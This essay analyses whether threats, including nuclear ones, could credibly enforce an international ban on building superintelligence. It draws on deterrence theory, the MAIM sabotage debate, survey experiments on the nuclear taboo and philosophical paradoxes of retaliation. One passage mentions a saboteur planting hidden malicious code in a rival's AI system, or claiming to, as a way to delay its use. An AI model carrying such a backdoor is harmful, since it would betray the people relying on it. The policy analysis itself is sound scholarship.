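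Historians and political scientists still argue over whether reputation works like this. Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), studied how governments judged their opponents' threats in the 1930s and during the Berlin and Cuban crises. He found that they mainly considered the opponent's present power and interests and paid little attention to whether it had backed down before. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2015), in a statistical study of many more disputes, found that countries that had backed down faced more challenges afterwards. If Press is right, an enforcer gains little from nuclear punishment even when many future violators are watching.

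Superintelligence raises a further problem, because there may be no next time. Suppose punishment costs the enforcer K now and would later be worth V to it by deterring others. Let f be the chance that there is a later in which the enforcer survives and can still enforce anything. Punishing for reputation pays only if

f × V > K.

If f is 0.1, the future benefit must be more than ten times the present loss. Once a violator has built a superintelligence, the ban's supporters would put f close to zero. The enforcer would have a strong reputational reason to punish mainly if the finished technology turned out to be less decisive than feared, and a nuclear response would then seem grotesque.

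Threats can also lose credibility when everyone knows which confrontation will be the last. The economist Reinhard Selten illustrated this in 1978 with a chain store that faces a known number of competitors, one after another. Fighting the last competitor would deter no one else, so the store has no reason to do it. The last competitor knows this and would not be deterred by a fight with the second-to-last, so the store has no reason to fight that one either. The same reasoning applies back to the first competitor. Selten doubted that real firms would behave this way. In enforcing a ban, nobody would know which forbidden project was the last one that mattered, so the reputation argument still partly holds.

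Credibility also depends on the size of the violation, and most violations would be small. Hiding some chips or training a model slightly over the compute threshold would not be catastrophic in itself, and other states would see how the enforcer responded. An enforcer that responded every time with sanctions or sabotage might gain a useful reputation for enforcing the ban. But nobody would believe a threat to use nuclear weapons over a hidden warehouse of chips.

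### When a preventive strike is worth carrying out

A threat to strike an unfinished project is easier to believe because the strike can still prevent the loss, so the enforcer may prefer to carry it out when the final decision comes.

How strongly it prefers this depends on five quantities. Let p be the probability the enforcer assigns to the project ending in catastrophe if left alone, and L the loss from that catastrophe. Let s be the chance that a strike stops the project, q the chance that the strike leads to nuclear war, and N the loss from that war. (Two of these letters had other meanings in earlier formulas.)

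If the enforcer does nothing, its expected loss is p × L. If it strikes, the project survives with probability 1 − s, so the expected loss from the project falls to (1 − s) × p × L, but the enforcer has added an expected loss of q × N from nuclear war. Ignoring all other costs, striking is worthwhile when

s × p × L > q × N.

For illustration, suppose L is 8 billion lives, roughly everyone alive, and N is 1 billion. The inequality then gives the lowest probability of catastrophe at which a strike makes sense.

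| Chance the strike stops the project (s) | Chance it leads to nuclear war (q) | The enforcer's p must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | about 2% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | about 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 62.5% |

An enforcer that saw a 3% chance of extinction from the banned technology would have enough reason to strike if the strike were fairly effective and the risk of war modest. If the strike were ineffective and had an even chance of starting a nuclear war, the enforcer would have to think extinction more likely than not.

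The inequality also helps explain the disagreement over Yudkowsky's proposal. Someone who is certain that the project will kill everyone, and who puts s at 0.6, should strike even if nuclear war is certain to follow, because the strike would save 4.8 billion lives in expectation and the war would kill 1 billion. If s is only 0.1, the strike would save 0.8 billion in expectation, so the same person should hold back. A government that puts p at one in a thousand would need q below about 0.5%, even with s at 0.6.

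The inequality leaves out much that a real government would have to consider. First, governments do not value all lives equally. Suppose the enforcer counts only its own citizens, and expects extinction to kill all of them and nuclear war to kill half. N is then half of L instead of an eighth, so every threshold in the table is four times as high. The most favorable case now requires p to exceed about 8%. The least favorable requires 250%, which is impossible, so this government would never strike in that case. The violator knows that an enforcer facing a large nuclear arsenal is in roughly this position.

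The choice of N matters just as much. If a nuclear war killed 5 billion people, each threshold in the table would be five times as high. Counting future generations would lower the thresholds, since extinction would prevent all of them from existing, while a nuclear war might leave survivors who rebuild. It could make L so large that almost any risk of extinction would justify a strike. Few governments reason like that, but a violator would be unwise to assume it knows whether the enforcer does.

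Stopping the project may also mean giving up the benefits of a superintelligence that worked as intended. If those benefits would be worth as much as saving half a billion lives, the 2% threshold rises to about 8%. The comparison so far has also been with doing nothing, but the enforcer could first try sanctions or negotiation, and a strike has to be better than the best of these alternatives. However, q should include only the risk of nuclear war that the strike adds. If leaving the project alone would lead to a war anyway, because another rival would attack it, the strike adds less risk than it seems to.

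### Stopping a project or only delaying it

Nobody knows what s would be, and much of the debate over MAIM is about whether an attack could stop an AI project or only slow it down. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety are optimistic in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), their reply to critics of MAIM. They point out that frontier data centers are so large and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground, and that security at most laboratories is lax. They also argue that the supply chains for the best AI chips are so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. To protect itself, a developer would have to spend time and effort that it needs for the race.

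David Abecassis of MIRI is much less confident. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), he finds that each available attack is likely to cause a delay. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and could go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. A similar attack on AI chips would have to work on different kinds of hardware run by different organizations, and operators could cut the power before it spread far. It would also be hard to hit enough of the hardware with bombs and missiles.

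Abecassis adds some evidence from tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis as the governments involved. In the exercises he describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development. He calls this a limited sample. It is also weak evidence about real data centers, because the outcome of a strike in a game depends on the organizers' beliefs about strikes.

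Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a country can rebuild a data center or move its training elsewhere. They expect AI development to become less dependent on particular sites, and think a determined military could put its computers underground. They also argue that doubts about success weaken the threat, because a state can't convincingly threaten an attack it isn't confident would work. The target country may also deter the attacker. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so even a cyberattack could carry some risk of nuclear war.

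Writing alone, Delaney later estimated the probability of each step in the argument for MAIM, taking the United States as the leader and China as the attacker. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, a 60% chance that it would then attack or sabotage American AI, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of all three. The inputs are one analyst's judgments, and the 25% isn't an estimate of s, because it also accounts for the chance that China never acts. It also uses a low bar for success, a delay of at least six months.

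Delaney lists ways an attack might achieve more than this. A saboteur could plant hidden malicious code in an AI system, or merely claim to have, and the owner might then be afraid to use the system for military purposes. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could wreck electronics across a continent and set AI back by years. That might make s reasonably high, but the enforcer would have to be the first to use nuclear weapons.

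Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will hold back the most dangerous development for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify. Whether a delay is worth the risk depends on its length and on what people do with the time. If each attack delays the project by six months and carries an independent 10% chance of nuclear war, seven attacks would delay it by three and a half years, with about a 52% chance of nuclear war. The delay could still be worth that risk if researchers learned to control superintelligence in those years, or if the violator's government fell or changed its mind. If nothing changes, the enforcer will have taken the risk and still face the same project.

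An existing ban should make s higher than it would be in an open race. If the parties already monitor the world's advanced chips and control the factories that make them, a violator that loses its data center can't simply order replacements. That makes the argument about fragile supply chains much stronger than it is against a superpower with its own chip industry. Timing also matters, because a trained model is a set of files, and once the violator has copied them elsewhere, destroying the data center no longer destroys the model.

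An attack that can only delay a project has another weakness as a threat. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses its program whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja, who quote this objection, answer that the enforcer can keep raising the pressure. Abecassis thinks that a threat strong enough to deter a highly motivated state would probably have to include attacks on things unrelated to AI. But those attacks would be punishment, and the violator could again doubt that the enforcer would carry them out.

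### Whether the violator thinks the enforcer is afraid

The p in the inequality is the enforcer's estimate, and the violator's may be very different. A threatened strike can deter a government that sees no danger in superintelligence, provided that government thinks the enforcer sees enough danger to act.

Suppose the enforcer will strike if it puts the chance of catastrophe above 12.5%. Its private estimate is 20%, so it will strike. The violator thinks the talk of extinction is for show and guesses that the enforcer's real estimate is 5%. It builds the data center, and the enforcer bombs it. The threat failed to deter even though it was sincere and neither government was irrational. If the enforcer's real estimate were 5% and the violator guessed 20%, the enforcer would never strike, but it could succeed by bluffing. Arms Control Wonk (2014), a blog on nuclear weapons, includes among its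 maxims on deterrence that a bluff taken seriously deters better than a genuine threat taken for a bluff.

An enforcer can show that it fears a technology more convincingly by giving something up than by making speeches. The United States, for example, would show that it took the danger seriously if it shut down its own superintelligence projects, at great cost to its largest companies. If it instead let those companies continue while threatening to bomb a foreign laboratory for doing the same work, it would seem to be protecting its lead.

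Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments will be frightened enough to act. They argue that a state must be very confident in the danger before it risks war, and that most governments regard training an AI as normal and firing missiles at a data center as outrageous. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders who share that skepticism might find it hard to believe that Americans think otherwise. He also mentions China's history of issuing "final warnings" that came to little, which might lead American officials to dismiss a serious one.

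Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many American national security analysts already understand the stakes, and that Chinese analysts are probably just as alert. They expect opinions about what is normal to change as the danger becomes clearer, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right about the analysts, but the decision to strike would belong to political leaders, and a violator has to guess what those leaders believe.

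Fear of a rival's power could make a threat believable even without fear of extinction. Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, thinks Xi Jinping might reasonably suppose the United States will act before China completes its military buildup. He also thinks China may be considering a first move of its own, and that the most obvious one would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and the island's chip factories, perhaps without an invasion. For an enforcer with this motive, the inequality would use the expected loss from being dominated instead of the loss from extinction. The enforcer's threat might be quite credible, but the violator would have less reason to think complying would keep it safe.

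### The nuclear taboo and public opinion

The enforcer's government must also consider its own citizens and whether its officials could bring themselves to carry out the threat. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist, argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) and earlier work that American leaders came to regard using nuclear weapons first as unacceptable, and that fear of retaliation does not fully explain their restraint. In 1991, for example, the United States did not seriously consider using nuclear weapons against Iraq, which had none. If the taboo is strong, violators have little reason to fear nuclear punishment, though they may still fear conventional bombing.

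A taboo in this sense is stronger than a dislike. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) explains that someone who holds a true taboo won't easily change their mind when the costs and benefits change. Researchers can test for this by giving different people the same story with different costs and benefits and seeing whether support for using nuclear weapons changes.

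*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested whether Americans would support a nuclear strike in a scenario close to the enforcement problem. Participants read a mock news report about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was developing a nuclear bomb. The United States could destroy it with conventional or nuclear weapons, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success, but the conventional strike's chance varied between versions of the report. When both had a 90% chance, about 19% of people preferred the nuclear strike. That share rose to 39% when the conventional strike's chance fell to 70%, and to just over half when it fell to 45%. Those who opposed nuclear use seemed to do so largely because they feared setting a precedent that others might follow against the United States.

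Sagan and Valentino (2017) tested a scenario with far more deaths, modeled on the decision to bomb Hiroshima. In it, Iran has attacked an American warship, and the United States has invaded. American respondents chose between pressing on to Tehran, which would kill 20,000 American soldiers, and dropping a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. About 56% preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% still preferred it when it would kill 2 million.

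*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a larger version of this experiment, which 2,957 Americans took online in the autumn of 2024. The researchers varied the number of American soldiers who would die without a nuclear strike. Support for a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians rose from 13.8% when the story mentioned no number to 50% when it mentioned 40,000 soldiers. Support for a strike that would kill 2 million rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. Support was lower than in 2017, even when twice as many soldiers would die. The two samples came from different online panels, so this doesn't establish that Americans have become more reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

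The researchers also measured how punitive people were, using questions about the death penalty and whether some people deserve to suffer, among other subjects. The most punitive third were almost five times as likely as the least punitive to choose the nuclear strike, and more than 40% of them chose it to save only 100 soldiers. This is evidence against the premise that an enforcer won't act out of a desire to punish. But when the story mentioned no American deaths and the only downside of fighting on was political tension at home, support for the strike stayed at or below 20% even among the most punitive. Nuclear punishment for breaking a ban wouldn't save soldiers either, so this version of the story is probably the best guide to how much support it would get.

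Support also depended on which options people were shown. Of the people who first saw only the strike that would kill 2 million, 27.6% supported it. When the researchers added the smaller strike, support for using either bomb rose to 40%. One respondent said the smaller strike was "kind of like a bargain". A president choosing from the military's list of options might react the same way, and a violator cannot know what will be on that list.

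Together, these experiments make it hard to believe that most Americans hold a taboo in Tannenwald's sense. They don't refute her account of what leaders have done, because leaders know more than survey respondents and have to live with the results. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the stories are fictitious and lack real political stakes. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, in *International Organization*, calls the evidence impressive but contested, and argues that its theoretical problems make it a poor guide to the future of nuclear non-use. But in another experiment, support for nuclear use fell when people read vivid information about its effects, according to *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support*, a summary by the antiwar group World BEYOND War.

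A coalition would also have to worry about foreign opinion. Schwartz (2024) quotes an official American assessment from the early Cold War, which predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, but that many would doubt it was just, and that a larger share of people abroad would doubt it, especially in Western Europe. If the enforcer needs its allies to keep inspecting chips and applying sanctions, punishing a violator could drive them away and wreck the ban. American support for nuclear use may also be lower when the other side can fire back, which neither al-Qaeda nor Iran could do in any of these stories.

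## Commitment: binding oneself to retaliate

The argument that threats of nuclear punishment aren't believable depends on the enforcer being free to change its mind after a violation. An enforcer can try to give up that freedom beforehand by arranging things so that backing down would hurt it or be impossible. Strategists call such a step a commitment.

### Burning bridges

Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that negotiators can gain power over an opponent by limiting their own choices. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of a famous book on game theory. His standard example is an army that burns the bridge behind it. An enemy that expects the army to retreat may keep advancing, but once the bridge is gone, the enemy knows that going further means a battle and must decide whether it wants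 one.

The American garrison in West Berlin worked in a similar way. Its roughly 7,000 soldiers were far too few to stop the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die," Schelling wrote, and after their deaths no American president could have stayed out of the war.

An enforcer's inspectors posted at monitored data centers abroad would not deter a violation the way the garrison deterred an attack. The Soviet army would have had to go through the garrison, but a state that wants to build a banned technology can expel the inspectors, as North Korea did at the end of 2002, or build somewhere they have never been. The enforcer would then have to be the one to attack. In a story Schelling repeats, someone reminds Khrushchev that Berlin isn't worth a war to him either, and he answers, "No, but you are the ones that have to cross a frontier." A violator could give an enforcer the same answer about its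 data center.

A government can also stake its reputation. In 1955, the US Congress passed the Formosa Resolution, which authorized the president to defend Taiwan. Schelling thought its main purpose was to create an obligation by making retreat humiliating. He warned that a country can do this only for a few things, since a resolution for every small territory would "cheapen the currency". An enforcer of a technology ban would likewise weaken its commitments if it staked its reputation on every undeclared warehouse of chips.

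Vague commitments are weaker because the opponent expects the defender to choose the easiest interpretation. The Western powers had a clear commitment to West Berlin but a vague one to the city as a whole. When East Germany built the Wall in 1961, the Western powers decided that their obligations did not require them to knock it down. The MIRI draft treaty sets a precise limit on training runs, but it allows force only on "credible evidence" that a state is working toward superintelligence. A frightened enforcer could always decide that the evidence was not credible enough. Removing that discretion would make the threat firmer, but it would also oblige the enforcer to attack an innocent site if an error in the chip records seemed to show a violation.

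Governments have sometimes written such obligations into domestic law. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilize if the country was attacked, with or without orders, and to treat any order to stop as false. A milder American law of 1994, aimed at nuclear proliferation, required the president to impose sanctions on any state outside the five recognized nuclear powers that tested a nuclear device. India and Pakistan both tested in May 1998, and the president imposed the sanctions. But Congress remained free to change the law. By July it was making exceptions, partly to protect American wheat sales to Pakistan, and by the end of 2001 most of the sanctions were gone.

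The violator can also commit itself to retaliate. It might declare its AI program essential to national survival, or run military command systems in the forbidden data center, so that it could hardly ignore an attack there. Schelling advised governments not to help their opponents make such commitments. He thought Americans had strengthened the Soviet commitment to China by talking for years as if the two countries were a single bloc. An enforcer that followed his advice would describe its strike as aimed at a particular project rather than at the country.

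### Tying hands and sinking costs

Political scientists have since asked which kinds of commitment give an opponent reason to believe a threat. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes tying hands from sinking costs. A leader ties hands by arranging to suffer only if they back down, for instance by making a public promise that voters will punish them for breaking. A leader sinks costs by spending resources up front that cannot be recovered, for instance to mobilize troops.

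In the earlier numerical example, the enforcer lost 10 from a violation of the ban and another 50 if it responded with nuclear weapons. If the enforcer ties its hands, it adds a penalty A for backing down, so it loses 10 + A if it does nothing and 60 if it fires. It will therefore fire only if A is greater than 50, but it's hard to think of a political embarrassment as bad as suffering a nuclear attack. Tying hands works much better for smaller threats. If the enforcer would lose only 2 by imposing sanctions, a modest amount of embarrassment is enough to make it impose them.

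Sinking costs can reveal how much the enforcer cares, but it doesn't change the final choice, because the money is gone whether or not the enforcer fires. Suppose one government fears extinction and values compliance with the ban at 100, while another merely wants to protect its lead and values compliance at 20. Only the first would spend 30 on a gesture, even if the gesture were certain to secure compliance. If the enforcer closed its own superintelligence projects, for example, other states would have more reason to expect it to strike a forbidden project while a strike could still stop it. But they would have little more reason to expect nuclear punishment afterwards, because an enforcer can care enormously about a violation and still see no use in avenging it.

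In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this also creates a greater risk of war. But many military preparations tie hands and sink costs at the same time. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that a state pays for mobilization whatever happens, and that mobilization makes fighting more attractive by improving the state's chance of winning. In his model, bluffing is possible. If an enforcer moved bombers within range of a data center, the violator would have to take the threat more seriously but still couldn't be sure the bombers would attack.

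The two methods also differ when the accusation is false. Suppose a president has promised on television to destroy a secret data center, and new evidence suggests the building is an ordinary warehouse. Tied hands give the president a reason to strike anyway, or at least to doubt the new evidence. Money already spent on inspections or on closing American projects creates no such pressure.

### Retaliation by machine

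The extreme form of tying hands is to leave the decision to a machine. Herman Kahn, a strategist who had worked at RAND, described one, which he called the Doomsday Machine, in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). A computer deep underground would be connected to sensors across the United States and to a device able to kill everyone on Earth. If the computer detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the country, it would set off the device.

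Kahn also imagined a version that would enforce rules. The United States would publish a criminal code listing everything the Soviet Union was forbidden to do, and the computer would destroy the world if it detected a violation. Such a machine would enforce a ban with nuclear weapons and remove all doubt about the enforcer's will to retaliate. Kahn did not want anyone to build these machines. He thought they would be frightening, persuasive and perhaps even fairly cheap, but that no government should accept a device that could kill so many people without anyone being able to intervene.

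Schelling wrote that it would not be crazy for the United States to arrange things so that it had to carry out its threat, provided that the Soviet leaders understood the arrangement and had control over themselves. A technology ban makes both conditions harder to meet. A government may not control every company or army laboratory on its territory, and it may sincerely disagree about whether a system counts as superintelligence.

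The machine would also need to recognize a violation. Five nuclear explosions are hard to mistake for anything else, but the machine would have to infer forbidden computing from electricity use, chip records and informants. Suppose it watched 200 sites, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of producing a false alarm that triggered the response. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such alarm would be about 18%. No deterrent benefit is likely to justify that risk if the response is nuclear.

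The Soviet Union built a system, called Perimeter, that resembled Kahn's machine but was far from fully automated. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who described it publicly in 1993, and Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command systems. By their accounts, it entered service in the mid-1980s, and Soviet leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the links to the high command had failed, a small crew in a protected bunker would gain the authority to launch. The crew could send up rockets that would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

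Yarynich said that Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter and rejected it. He thought the system made war by mistake less likely, because leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths would feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it can hardly have been meant as a public commitment. A Russian commander said in 2011 that the system was still on duty, but there is little reliable public information about how it works now. Its history gives little support to automatic enforcement, because the Soviet military apparently wanted a person to make the last decision even if the whole country was being destroyed.

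Automatic responses are much easier to defend when governments can reverse them. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, any of the other participants could complain to the UN Security Council of serious violations, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September despite Russian and Chinese objections. A ban on superintelligence could include a similar procedure, which would avoid the problem in the MIRI draft of requiring consensus for an inspection. A mistaken complaint would do economic harm, but the Council could lift the sanctions again.

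### Intending what it would be wrong to do

If an enforcer can't use a machine, it has to make itself willing to retaliate, and philosophers have argued over whether it could do that without becoming irrational or wicked. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, defined the hardest case, which he called a Special Deterrent Situation. A defender is in one if it reasonably and correctly believes four things:

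1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offense, it probably has to intend to harm innocent people if the offense occurs.
2. That intention would very probably deter the offense.
3. The harm it threatens and the harm it wants to prevent are both very large, and the threatened harm is about as great or smaller.
4. If the offense occurred anyway, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

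According to a common moral principle, it is wrong to intend to do what one knows is wrong. Someone who decides to kill his neighbor at the next insult is about as bad as a murderer, even if the insult never comes. The philosopher Anthony Kenny and others concluded from this principle that nuclear deterrence was immoral, because it involved a conditional intention to kill innocent people.

Kavka thought deterrent intentions were an exception to the rule that it is wrong to intend a wrongful act. People normally intend to do something because they want to do it or want its results. A defender who forms a deterrent intention hopes never to act on it, and its benefit comes from changing what someone else does. He argued that when enough lives are at stake and the risk of having to act is small, it is right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

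Kavka also concluded that a rational and good defender couldn't form the intention to retaliate, because he would know that he had conclusive reasons not to do it. He would be "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". It might therefore be right for a good person to try to become worse, say through re-education that left him more vengeful. Kavka compared this with handing the decision to a machine or to other people known to be eager to punish.

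A government can bind itself to retaliate more easily than a person can, because it chooses its officers. Schelling mentions proposals to give nuclear weapons directly to German troops, on the theory that Soviet leaders would expect Germans to be less reluctant to fire. An enforcer could likewise give control of its response to a commander who hated the violator, but that commander would judge doubtful evidence poorly.

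Few enforcers of a ban would meet all of Kavka's conditions. The second can fail because a violator that badly wants superintelligence may not be very likely to give in. The third depends on how dangerous the technology is. If an enforcer thought a violation had a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people, it would expect 80 million deaths from the violation, so a threat to kill 100 million people would involve more deaths than it was meant to prevent.

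The first condition fails if bluffing works well enough, and Kavka thought it usually would. Each new British prime minister writes letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office, so a prime minister could order the submarines not to fire and nobody would know. A coalition enforcing a ban would find it much harder to keep such a bluff secret, because several governments would have to agree on it and any one of them could leak it.

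### When the threat has just failed

In 1983, Kavka illustrated the difficulty of forming such an intention with a puzzle. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire can tell what you really intend and will pay before the time comes to drink, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. You know now that you will have no reason to drink tomorrow afternoon, so it's hard to see how you could honestly intend to do it.

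An enforcer faces a similar puzzle. Suppose that without a sincere threat to retaliate, a violation is certain and the enforcer will lose 10. The threat would cut the chance of a violation to 5%, but if it failed and the enforcer retaliated, the enforcer would lose 60. Its expected loss with the threat is 5% of 60, or 3, so it has a good reason to form the intention to retaliate. But if the violator finishes its system anyway, the enforcer will lose 10 if it holds its fire and 60 if it retaliates.

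David Gauthier argued in 1984 that a state attacked despite its threat to retaliate should carry out the threat. MacIntosh (1991) sets out Gauthier's reasoning in *Retaliation Rationalized*. It cannot be rational to intend an irrational act. Intending to retaliate is rational because the intention gives the best expected result, so retaliating must be rational too. In Gauthier's view, people should adopt the disposition that would serve them best and act on it, rather than judge each act separately by its consequences.

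David Lewis accepted that forming the intention to retaliate could be right but denied that this made retaliation right. "To form an intention today is one thing," Lewis (1984) wrote in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*. "To retaliate tomorrow is something else." These are different acts, so one can approve of the first and condemn the second without contradiction. Unfortunately, a right act may then cause a wrong one. Lewis's enforcer was right to make the threat but, once it has failed, should accept the loss of 10.

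Another objection, from Mark Vorobej as reported by MacIntosh, is that even if people should act on the best disposition, as Gauthier assumes, the best disposition changes once the threat has failed. A vengeful disposition might prevent a violation, but after the violation it can only add 50 to the enforcer's losses. If the enforcer can still reconsider, it should drop its plan to retaliate, and a violator that expects this won't believe the threat. MacIntosh finds this persuasive but thinks an enforcer can avoid the problem by changing its preferences before the crisis. If it had come to want revenge more than it feared the added losses, it would be acting rationally when it fired.

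In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew his defense of deterrence by distinguishing threats from assurances. If a farmer promises to help with a neighbor's harvest in return for help with his own, keeping the promise takes work but still leaves him better off than if he had never made it. Gauthier thought this made it rational to keep the promise. By the same test, it is rational to drink the toxin, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Carrying out a failed threat does not pass this test, because the enforcer that fires loses 60, when it would have lost only 10 if it had never threatened anybody. Retaliating is therefore irrational, and a rational enforcer that knows this cannot sincerely threaten to do it.

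Gauthier allowed an exception for threats that belong to a general policy. A company that always retaliates when competitors cut prices may lose money in one price war and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. An enforcer might argue the same way. Suppose ten states would each violate the ban, and the enforcer would lose 10 from each violation, or 100 in total. The policy deters nine of them, but the tenth goes ahead. Retaliating adds a loss of 50, which brings the enforcer's total to 60. That is still better than 100, so by Gauthier's test it may fire. Lewis could reply that the nine states have already been deterred, and that firing at the tenth does nothing to deter them again.

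Gauthier limited even this exception. He held that no rational agent can sincerely make an "apocalyptic threat", one that would bring utter disaster on the agent itself if it failed, because no past benefits could make up for the disaster. His revised theory might therefore permit a severe threat against a state that can't hit back hard, but it rules out a threat of nuclear punishment against Russia. MacIntosh finds problems with both of Gauthier's theories in a later paper, *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*.

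Lewis thought the paradox had little to do with actual nuclear deterrence. After a nuclear attack, an American president would know roughly where some bombs had exploded but not how much of the country would survive or how many enemy missiles were still unfired. A counterattack might be useless, or it might save what was left. The president would so never knowingly face a choice between pure revenge and restraint, and could intend to retaliate if it seemed right at the time. Lewis believed this intention, backed by an enormous arsenal, was frightening enough to deter an attack.

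Lewis's answer works less well for a ban. When a state has built a forbidden AI system, the enforcer has not been bombed, its communications work, and its analysts can study the evidence. It may well know that killing people in the violator's cities would achieve nothing. But if it has reason to think an attack could still stop the system, the attack would be denial, and the paradox wouldn't arise. An enforcer that followed Lewis would therefore threaten only what it might still have good reason to do after the violation.

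### Nuclear threats against chemical and biological weapons

The United States has hinted at nuclear retaliation over other prohibited weapons before. In January 1991, just before the war to free Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein in a letter that Iraq would pay a "terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Bush did not mention nuclear weapons in the letter. James Baker, the secretary of state, later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that the United States might use them, although Bush had already decided not to. Officials came to call this approach calculated ambiguity.

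Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons in the war, and some Iraqi officials later said that fear of nuclear retaliation was the reason. But Iraq did set fire to more than 600 oil wells, which the same letter had forbidden, and Bush left Hussein in power. It is therefore hard to attribute much of Iraq's restraint to the nuclear hint. Iraq may have had other reasons, including the fear that the coalition would march on Baghdad.

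Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued against such threats in "The Commitment Trap" (2000). He accepted that they might deter some attacks, but said they also make a nuclear response more likely if an attack comes anyway. A threat becomes believable partly by putting the president's reputation at stake, so after an attack the president will feel pressure to use nuclear weapons to avoid seeming weak.

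A threat to retaliate can make an attack less likely and still raise the chance of nuclear use, because it also makes retaliation more likely if an attack comes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without a threat there is a 10% chance of a chemical attack and a 1% chance that the president would answer it with nuclear weapons. The chance of nuclear use is then 0.1%. If a threat halves the chance of an attack to 5% but raises the chance of a nuclear response to 20%, the chance of nuclear use rises tenfold, to 1%. Schelling thought that Kennedy's speech of October 1962, which promised a "full retaliatory response" to any nuclear missile launched from Cuba, had also made retaliation more likely. In his view, merely announcing the policy must have made all-out war after a single explosion somewhat more likely.

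Leaders can sometimes back down from a public threat. In 2012, President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. A year later, a sarin attack near Damascus killed many hundreds of people. Obama prepared air strikes, then asked Congress for approval, and finally accepted a Russian proposal for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. His statement had plainly put pressure on him to use force, but he was able to resist it. However, he was not being asked to use nuclear weapons, and Syria had weapons it could give up. A state that had finished a superintelligence might be unable to restore the previous situation, even if it wanted to.

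The closest precedent for a nuclear threat against a forbidden facility is from 1996, when American officials believed that Libya was building an underground chemical weapons plant at Tarhuna. In April, Harold Smith, a senior Pentagon official, told reporters that the United States had no conventional weapon able to destroy the plant, but that a new earth-penetrating nuclear bomb could. Two weeks later, the Pentagon said it was not considering a nuclear attack on the plant. It disowned the threat even though Libya had no nuclear weapons and Smith's remark concerned denial (destroying the plant), which is usually more believable than a threat of punishment.

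Sagan's trap would be worse if an enforcer's nuclear threat rested on a mistaken accusation. A chemical attack leaves victims and samples to examine, but a government accused of secretly training a superintelligence might be unable to prove that it hadn't. Meanwhile, the enforcer's reputation would suffer each day it delayed carrying out its threat.

### The compliance condition in American nuclear assurances

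A nuclear-armed state can also support a ban by promising not to use nuclear weapons against others only if they obey it. In its Nuclear Posture Review of April 2010, the Obama administration declared that the United States would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and complied with their nuclear non-proliferation obligations. If such a state used chemical or biological weapons, it would face a devastating conventional response. This promise removed much of the earlier ambiguity, although the administration reserved the right to change it if biological weapons became more dangerous.

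The promise did not cover states that broke the treaty's rules. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, applied this to Iran and North Korea, saying that for a proliferator "all options are on the table". But the review also stated that the United States had not become any more willing to use nuclear weapons against countries that the promise didn't cover, so a violator lost a guarantee without coming under a definite threat.

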